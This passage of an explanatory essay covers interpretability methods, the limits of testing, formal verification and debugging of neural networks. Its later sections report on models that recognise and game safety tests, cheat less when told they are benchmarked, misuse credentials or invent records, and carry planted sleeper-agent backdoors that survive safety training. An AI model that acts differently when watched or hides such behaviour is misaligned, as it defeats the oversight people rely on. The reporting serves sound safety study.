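Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues see that the rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, some 8,000 passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. They still could not have predicted when the jump would come, and they point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network.

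### Another way to do the same sum

Networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on a circle, but took the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the angles. The researchers call this method the Pizza because it divides the inside of the circle into slices.

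On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies just inside 1 o'clock. Both are on the straight line from 1 to 7, as are the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2. Each answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer by computing which line the midpoint is on.

Using the midpoint fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because the midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 10 + 4 should give 2 and 11 + 5 should give 4, but both pairs have the same midpoint. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

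Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza method depended on its width and the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. The Clock method has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes easier. In one network without normal attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs once the researchers had isolated a circle. The Clock formula still accounted for 75%, so a wrong description of a mechanism can fit a network's outputs fairly well.

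*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the solutions found in networks trained on modular addition are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same method may therefore depend on how abstractly the method is described.

Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the analysis, which had used coordinates suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 6 by 5 then means adding their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8, and subtracting 6 because the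 powers repeat after six steps. The result is the second power, 2, which is the remainder of 30 divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the networks' weights become readable.

### Extracting features from a language model

Nanda and colleagues could recognise trigonometry in a network's weights, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers usually begin by looking for its features. Under the superposition hypothesis, these features are overlapping directions in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without anyone naming them in advance.

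1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to reproduce those activations. Its middle layer has many more units than the layer it reads, and each unit has a direction of its own.
3. They give it the loss |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …), where x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the reproduction, and f₁, f₂ and so on for the activations of the units. The second term penalises the use of many units at once, and the setting λ determines how strongly.
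4. They collect the passages that activate each unit most and label it, often with help from another language model.

In the earlier example with three topics and two neurons, a text about kettles gave the activations (−0.5, 0.866). An autoencoder that has learned the three directions turns this pair into 0 for chess, 1 for kettles and 0 for tax law. It can then reproduce the pair exactly by multiplying the kettle direction by 1. Gradient descent tends to find such directions because most texts involve few topics, so having one unit for each topic reproduces the activations well with a small penalty.

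A feature's label describes what the feature occurs with, but the model may not use the feature for anything. Researchers test this by changing the feature's activation, leaving the rest alone, and looking at the output. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and even described itself as the bridge. This shows that later parts of the network respond to the feature, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses it, because the activation never gets that high in normal use.

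### Tracing a circuit

To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to know how features affect each other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that this is hard with autoencoders, because each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, and every neuron applies its own fixed function. They instead used transcoders, which imitate what a whole layer of neurons does to its input, using a wider layer in which few units are active. An autoencoder only reproduces the activations at one point in the model. With transcoders, researchers can directly calculate the effect of one feature on another.

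In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into a way to diagram how a model processes a single prompt. In one example, a model reads the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and an N, and correctly continues with DAG.

1. Researchers train transcoders to stand in for the model's neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features.
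2. For the chosen prompt, they add a correction that cancels the transcoders' errors, and they hold the attention pattern fixed. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6.
4. They remove the features with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs 20% of the explained behaviour.
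5. They group and label what remains, which can still include hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.
6. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The diagram for DAG has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position, and these together promote DAG. If this is correct, suppressing the features for "Digital" should weaken the D and affect the other letters much less.

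The last step is essential because the replacement might reach the same output by a different route. A transcoder's penalty for using many features could even favour a shortcut over the original's longer chain of steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that interventions generally had the kind of effect their diagrams predicted, with some deviations. The correction in the second step also makes it hard to see how accurate the imitation is. Without the correction, on prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but not very confident, their best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

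Other groups have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### The case of 36 + 59

Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it answered correctly.

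The researchers found two main paths that worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 without making the answer wrong.

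The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, for example where the year of a journal issue can be calculated from its volume number. This suggests that the model reuses a general piece of arithmetic and has not simply memorised 36 + 59.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method, which people learn at school, would give the right answer, but it does not match the two paths in the trace. The mismatch may arise because the model learned to add by predicting the results of sums, but learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Pretraining on those texts does nothing to make the explanation agree with the computation.

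In this case, the model answered immediately. If a model instead writes out the carrying step in its chain of thought before it answers, that text becomes part of its input and may well affect the result.

The 36 + 59 example is also not typical. The researchers estimated that their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in the paper are successes. Even in those cases, they said they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse.

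### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that gives less detail about each step but works on many prompts without a new trace for each one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to find directions in the activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Using a tool called the Jacobian lens, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at each layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current position and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate the general tendency to say a word from its use in one context. This gives them a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, which they can use to read an activation as a ranked list of tokens.

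One test prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the model answers 8. In its middle layers, "spider" appears high on the list, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. If an activation contains 3 units along the "spider" direction and none along the "ant" direction, the swap leaves none along "spider" and 3 along "ant", and changes nothing else.

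The researchers repeated this swap on 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. It produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would insert the answer itself. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at clearly earlier layers, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

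The main claim of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is that many parts of the model draw on the same small set of directions. For example, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps were less reliable in a broader test of 16 kinds of question, where they worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

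The name comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialised processes, and people can report and reason with that part. The paper takes no position on whether language models feel anything. It also notes that transformers lack some features of the theory, such as the loops through which brain regions send signals back to each other.

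The workspace seems to matter for some tasks and not for others. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then called the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

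These results show which intermediate concepts the model uses, but not how it computes them. For example, the lens does not show how earlier layers get from "spins webs" to "spider", or how later layers get from "spider" to 8. It also covers at most 10% of the variation in the activations. It works with single tokens, so it can list "spider" and "legs" but not the relation between them. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists, and they have no way to predict whether a new task will depend on the workspace.

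Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company has released code and a demonstration on open models, which should help others check whether other models have the same structure.

### Unstable features and missing parts

Researchers may learn little about a model from a feature, even one with a convincing label. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two different sets of features can both be useful, but researchers cannot treat either as the definitive list of concepts the model uses.

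Barez and colleagues discuss this instability and several other faults of autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that take over part of what another feature represents. For instance, a feature for words that begin with S may be inactive for "snake" because a separate snake feature already encodes the initial S. Someone who relied on the first feature's label would wrongly expect it to activate for "snake" and would have no warning of the error.

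Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers whose parameters were random numbers, so the networks had learned nothing. The features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, according to a standard automatic score. This can happen because a random network still turns different texts into different activations, and an autoencoder can pick up patterns in the texts themselves. A plausible label is therefore no evidence that the network learned a mechanism. Researchers need interventions, or at least a comparison with a random network, to show that it did.

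The methods also leave out a large part of the computation. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Circuit tracing also holds the attention pattern fixed, so it can show what information moves from one word to another, but not why. In the DAG example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention, which their method doesn't explain.

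### Complete and partial explanations

Given these limits, researchers disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a network's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on practical tasks. OpenAI's work on models whose weights are mostly zero is closer to the ambitious kind, since the aim is to produce small circuits that people can fully understand.

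Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition paper, has moved towards the pragmatic side. In 2025 his team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on labelled activations. The task was to recognise harmful requests, including kinds not in the training examples. The probes did better, although they reveal nothing about the steps of the computation. The team then put less effort into autoencoders and later argued openly for pragmatic goals. Its reasoning is persuasive where the task is clear and researchers can measure success. It is less helpful for behaviours that nobody has thought to look for, because somebody has to choose what a detector should detect.

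Researchers can name the computation behind every answer the addition network gives, but for language models they can do this only for some behaviours, usually one prompt at a time.

Predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs is harder. Someone who knows that a network uses the Pizza method can predict that it will do worst on nearly opposite numbers. The trace of 36 + 59 similarly suggests that the model will make mistakes when its estimate is off by 5 or more, but researchers would still have to find out when that happens.

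Researchers have made the most progress in predicting the effects of changes. Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 70% of the time, which is far better than chance, given how many words the model could have produced. But a swap changes one concept while the model processes one prompt, and engineers usually change a model by training it further, which can alter all its parameters.

Researchers are furthest from being able to rule out behaviours. They can do so for the addition network without understanding it, because a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in a moment. A computer could also test a language model on all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, but not in every text where those sums might appear. To show that the model never gets one wrong, researchers would have to establish that one path's estimate is always close enough and that the other path handles all 100 pairs of last digits, which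 might be feasible. They would also have to show that nothing else in the model can ever interfere with the two paths, which would require understanding the rest of the model.

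## What tests can show when the mechanism is unknown

Most networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. Two networks with different mechanisms, such as the Clock and Pizza methods of addition, can therefore agree on every test and still disagree on an untested input.

Barez and colleagues point out that one model may rely on patterns that hold generally and another on a shortcut that happens to work in the test data. Both can get the same score, and the difference may not show until someone uses them in a new setting.

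### Asthma and pneumonia

A research project in the mid-1990s compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate method.

That method was a neural network. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about each patient, scored 0.77. On another set, the network led by only about 0.02.

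The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, but only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have missed that treatment, and their risk would have been much higher.

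The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing from the same kind of data. They knew how to correct this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned trial on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

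Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test would also have gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so predicting low risk for them would have counted as correct, and a corrected network might have scored worse.

A different test could have exposed the rule without anyone looking inside the network. The researchers could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. But they would have had to think of testing asthma, or else test every fact and combination of facts. The records in the second set contained 46 facts about each patient, which form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a doctor would have had to judge whether each effect made sense.

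Caruana and colleagues returned to that second set, with its 14,199 patients, and trained a readable model of a newer type. It calculates a risk score as

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a similar function for a pair of facts. The model used all 46 facts and ten of the pairs, so a doctor could look through 56 graphs and redraw any that seemed wrong. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it recovered most of the lead that the network had had on those records.

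The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports the researchers' belief that the old network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based system had not learned them. This is still an inference, since nobody checked the network itself, but it suggests that the researchers were right to worry about more than asthma.

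Readable models do well here partly because each input already means something to a doctor. The same method would be little use for the refund network's photographs, because it would draw a separate graph for each pixel's brightness.

### What 10,000 passed tests show

Suppose testers draw 10,000 requests at random from those a system will meet in use, and it handles all of them correctly. If the system fails on a share p of requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the usual 95% upper bound, set this chance to 5%:

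(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

With a failure rate above 3 in 10,000, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. But even a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so it falls slowly.

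| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To rule out more than one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need to run 300 million tests. They would also need to recognise every failure, which is hard if the output is a long program or a medical opinion.

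Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, takes a harsher view of testing. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. He argues that if the program passes 120 tests, people know only that it works for those 120 cases. He thinks the same is true of a neural network because nobody has a manageable theory of how it works.

If 120 tests are a random sample of real uses, passing all of them puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.5%, whatever the mechanism. Worden is still right that passing tests can't show that the table is correct for every pair of numbers unless the tests cover every pair. For an ordinary calculator, engineers can prove that the method of multiplication works for every pair, then use tests to check that the device follows it.

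A theory of a network does not have to list every weight. The account of the addition network as a set of clocks is much shorter than its list of parameters and predicts its answers well. This is a problem for Worden's other argument, that nobody could ever construct a manageable theory of a large network because it would have to list billions of weights. Nobody yet knows, however, whether large language models have a similarly short description.

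### When use differs from the test

The calculation above assumes that the tests resemble the system's actual use. Engineers call a difference between the two "distribution shift", and even a change in the proportions of different kinds of input can make the calculation inaccurate.

Suppose 1% of the shop's 10,000 test requests concern furniture, and the network gets all 100 of them right. The upper bound on its failure rate for furniture is then about 3 in 100. If the shop expands and furniture grows to 20% of its requests, failures on furniture alone could reach 0.6% of all requests. That would be 600,000 failures in 100 million uses, or 20 times the earlier limit. If the shop also starts selling plants, which were not in the tests, the old results put no limit on failures with plants.

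In the pneumonia project, using the network's predictions could have caused the shift. The records described patients whose doctors had chosen treatments without the network. If hospitals had then used its predictions to decide who should stay, they would have changed the treatment and therefore the outcomes.

Tasks can also differ in length between testing and use. If each step of a task has a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a task with 1,000 independent steps fails about 26% of the time. In a 2026 post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI recommends that tests match the tasks models are given in use, in both kind and length. The company also turned failures it had seen in use into new tests, and found that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in practice. This helps with known problems, but somebody has to see a failure before they can write a test for it.

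Barez and colleagues describe two more ways test results can mislead. Language models train on so much internet text that it may include test questions, and a single copy of a test in the training data can raise a model's score. Developers may also update a model after testing it, so the results are for a version that nobody uses any more.

Adversarial users cause a more serious problem because they look for failures deliberately. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in response to one request in 10 million. A random test of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of including such a request. An attacker who sends 10 million random variations can expect to find one, and can usually find one in far fewer attempts by using each answer to choose the next. The attacker can then publish that request for thousands of people to use. How often the chatbot fails then depends on what those people want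 from it, rather than on the original rate of one in 10 million.

Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes "auditor agents", AI systems that change a task, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, or invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search is more likely than random testing to find rare failures. But if it finds nothing, testers cannot apply the formula above, because they did not choose their attempts at random, and a better search might have found a failure.

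### Models that recognise a test

A test can also differ from real use because it looks like a test. It may have placeholder names, an implausibly easy chance to misbehave, or tools that give inconsistent responses. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a language model notices such clues, though the term does not imply that the model is conscious. A model that notices them may behave differently than it would in real use, which would make its test results a poor guide to that behavior.

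Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for the instructions responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone writing instructions for it.

Models are quite good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They used the same measure as the pneumonia study, which here gives the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

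Every model in the study judged records produced by Claude models to be more like real use, so a score depended somewhat on which models had produced the real conversations. The researchers partly corrected this possible flaw. The study also measures only whether a model can identify a test when asked, and a model that can do so may not consider whether a task is a test while working on it.

Some models bring up the possibility of being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs of some scenarios. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, say that such awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests.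 They report on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company's o3 and newer models reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during training meant to improve their abilities. This is to be expected, since training favours whatever raises the score.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

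Measuring how much this awareness changes behaviour is harder, because researchers need to compare a test with similar situations in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether six models would respect warnings, then looked for comparable cases in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

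All six models behaved worse in the test than in real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though one might expect the opposite. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

The likely explanation is that the models often guessed wrong about what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should heed the warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, and it may well have treated the genuine warning as one of those instructions.

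Hsu and Arnesen note that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for choosing between models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate for each one.

A smaller experiment from the same month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), found a change in the other direction. peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a test could make a model seem much more honest than it is.

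Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models complied with requests when the models appeared to be under observation and when they did not. The difference was above 1% in only five models. A 2026 study it cites found that models often behave much the same even when their output states that they are being tested. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that linked such statements to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

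Researchers can test whether a model's internal representation of being tested affects its behaviour by changing the activations that encode it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which this changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. This makes it hard to correct test results by a standard amount.

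Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable check either, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic admits its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

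More realistic tests should help, but OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a replay of real conversations can be recognized as a test, because another model has to simulate the tool responses and can make revealing mistakes.

### A planted behaviour

A model could also pass its tests because they never contain the input that triggers a particular behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built such models on purpose. According to Barez and colleagues, Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code if the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code with security flaws if it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

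Researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This often made things worse, because the models got better at hiding the behaviour.

Gradient descent may explain why the behaviour lasted. Suppose the behaviour depended on a single neuron that is active only when the year is 2024. The gradient for each weight leading out of a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activation. On prompts from 2023 that activation is zero, so the gradient is zero and training leaves those weights unchanged. A real language model probably spreads the behaviour over many neurons, but training on prompts where the model already behaves well similarly creates little pressure to change whatever makes it behave badly elsewhere.

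Random tests would have missed it as well. If every test prompt said 2023, the models could have passed 10,000 tests or 10 million.

In a follow-up the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of such models. The probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour was about to occur with an AUC above 0.99. This is good evidence that activations can contain a warning that earlier outputs did not. But detecting the behaviour did not remove it, and the researchers could check their probes only because they knew which models had a planted behaviour and when it would appear, which nobody knows for a commercial model.

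The original experiment shows that if a model had behaviour of this kind, standard safety training might not remove it, and finding that the model behaved well afterwards would not be strong evidence that it was gone. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers put it there.

### Proofs about every input

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested, because it proves mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a range.

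Suppose the shop has two estimates of how badly an item is damaged, one from the photograph (x₁) and one from the customer's message (x₂). Both lie between 0 and 1. A small network with two neurons measures how much they disagree:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = h₁ + h₂

The shop wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to work out the range of each neuron separately. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 at the same time, which cannot happen.

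A more careful proof splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is zero and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. This gives the shop a proof that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible pairs of estimates.

The number of cases to check grows quickly with the number of neurons. If 300 neurons can each be active or inactive, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but no known method is fast for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of networks of about this size that took five inputs and gave advice on avoiding collisions between aircraft. One property was that if another aircraft was far away and much slower,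 the network's score for "clear of conflict" would stay within a fixed limit.

Researchers have since verified some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove a modest property, for example that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will change its label. Such a proof covers a huge number of nearly identical images, but the next photograph needs a new proof. Commercial language models are thousands of times larger, and their users want assurances about all kinds of text, not slight variations on one example.

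Understanding a mechanism can make a proof much shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and a proof that doesn't use the mechanism has to run the network on all of them. But suppose we know that the network pays the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Then we can check whether the larger of any two numbers gets more attention, which involves only 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs, and whether the network copies each number correctly.

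Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees. This supports part of Worden's argument, because a theory of the device does make general proofs easier, but also shows that people can sometimes find such a theory for a trained network.

The method had difficulty with the small irregularities that the explanation left out. If 1,000 of them could each change the output by 0.01, a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total change of 10, even if they nearly always cancel out. Larger networks have many more of these irregularities.

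Even with faster methods, engineers would still have to state precisely what to prove. "Never approve a refund above $200" is easy to state because the price is one of the network's inputs. "Never approve a refund for an undamaged item" is much harder because it depends on the rule for recognising damage, which the shop could not write.

For a chatbot, "harmless" is even harder to define. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and neither is in the text. An explanation of how a poison works could help a nurse or a murderer. Worden similarly argues that predicting the consequences of an AI's actions requires a model of people and society as well as physics. Developers could train a second network to label answers as harmful or harmless, and try to prove that the chatbot never gives an answer the second network labels harmful. The proof would be only as good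 as those labels, and developers would have to test the second network to find out how accurate they are.

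## How faults are found and repaired in a trained network

Once a fault appears, engineers can work on that one case, which is easier than ruling out faults they have never seen. Suppose the shop now uses a language model that its engineers fine-tuned on the 50,000 old requests, and the model approves a $900 refund for an undamaged coffee machine. With the written program, the engineers could have found the responsible rule in the log, but with the model they have to find the cause by experiment.

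### From a complaint to a repair

Engineers start by reproducing the fault, in this case a refund the model should have refused. Because the model's answers vary, they run the same request 100 times, and it approves the refund 31 times. Then they change one detail at a time. When they remove the customer's sentence about having shopped there for ten years, approvals fall to 2 in 100. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the sentence matters for this request. This doesn't show that the model favours loyal customers in general, because it may respond to any friendly personal detail.

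Next they search the training data and find 600 old requests in which customers mentioned their loyalty. Staff approved 80% of these, compared with 55% of the rest. The model could have learned the habit from the staff's decisions, or the loyal customers may have had better claims.

Some methods, such as TracIn, estimate how much a single training example contributed to an output. TracIn uses copies of the network saved during training. Suppose a step on one old request raised a certain weight by 0.01, and the loss for approving the coffee machine falls by 3 for every unit that this weight rises. The step lowered that loss by about 0.03, which made approval slightly more likely. TracIn adds up such effects over all the weights and saved copies. The total is only an estimate, because the later steps would also have been different without that request. Training again without the 600 requests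 would check their effect directly. Neither method helps with the pretraining data if another company trained the original model and kept its data secret.

Engineers can also compare versions. When a written program breaks somewhere in a series of 1,000 edits, a programmer can test the middle version, keep halving the range that contains the fault, and find the edit responsible in about ten tests. Engineers can search the copies saved during a training run in a similar way to find roughly when the fault appeared. But if they made five changes to the data and settings before the run, they cannot use the saved copies to separate the effects of those changes. Testing every combination would take 32 training runs.

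If the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, the engineers can read it. A line such as "ten years is a long time, so an exception seems fair" suggests a cause within seconds. To find out whether the line affected the decision, they can delete it and let the model continue from there.

Engineers can also look for the cause in the activations. Suppose they find a direction that is active when customers mention loyalty, and suppressing it lowers approvals from 31 to 6 in 100. That direction evidently accounts for most of the effect on this request. The remaining 6 approvals may have another cause or may be chance, since 6 and 2 in 100 are too close to tell apart.

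Finally, the engineers add 500 examples in which the model should refuse a loyal customer's request, and train it further. It now refuses the coffee machine refund all 100 times. But when they repeat their older tests, they find that it has also started refusing loyal customers whose goods really did arrive broken.

### Changing anything changes everything

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google named this problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. If engineers add or remove an input to a learned system, or change an input's typical values, training may alter how the system uses all the other inputs. Changing the training data or the learning rate may have the same effect.

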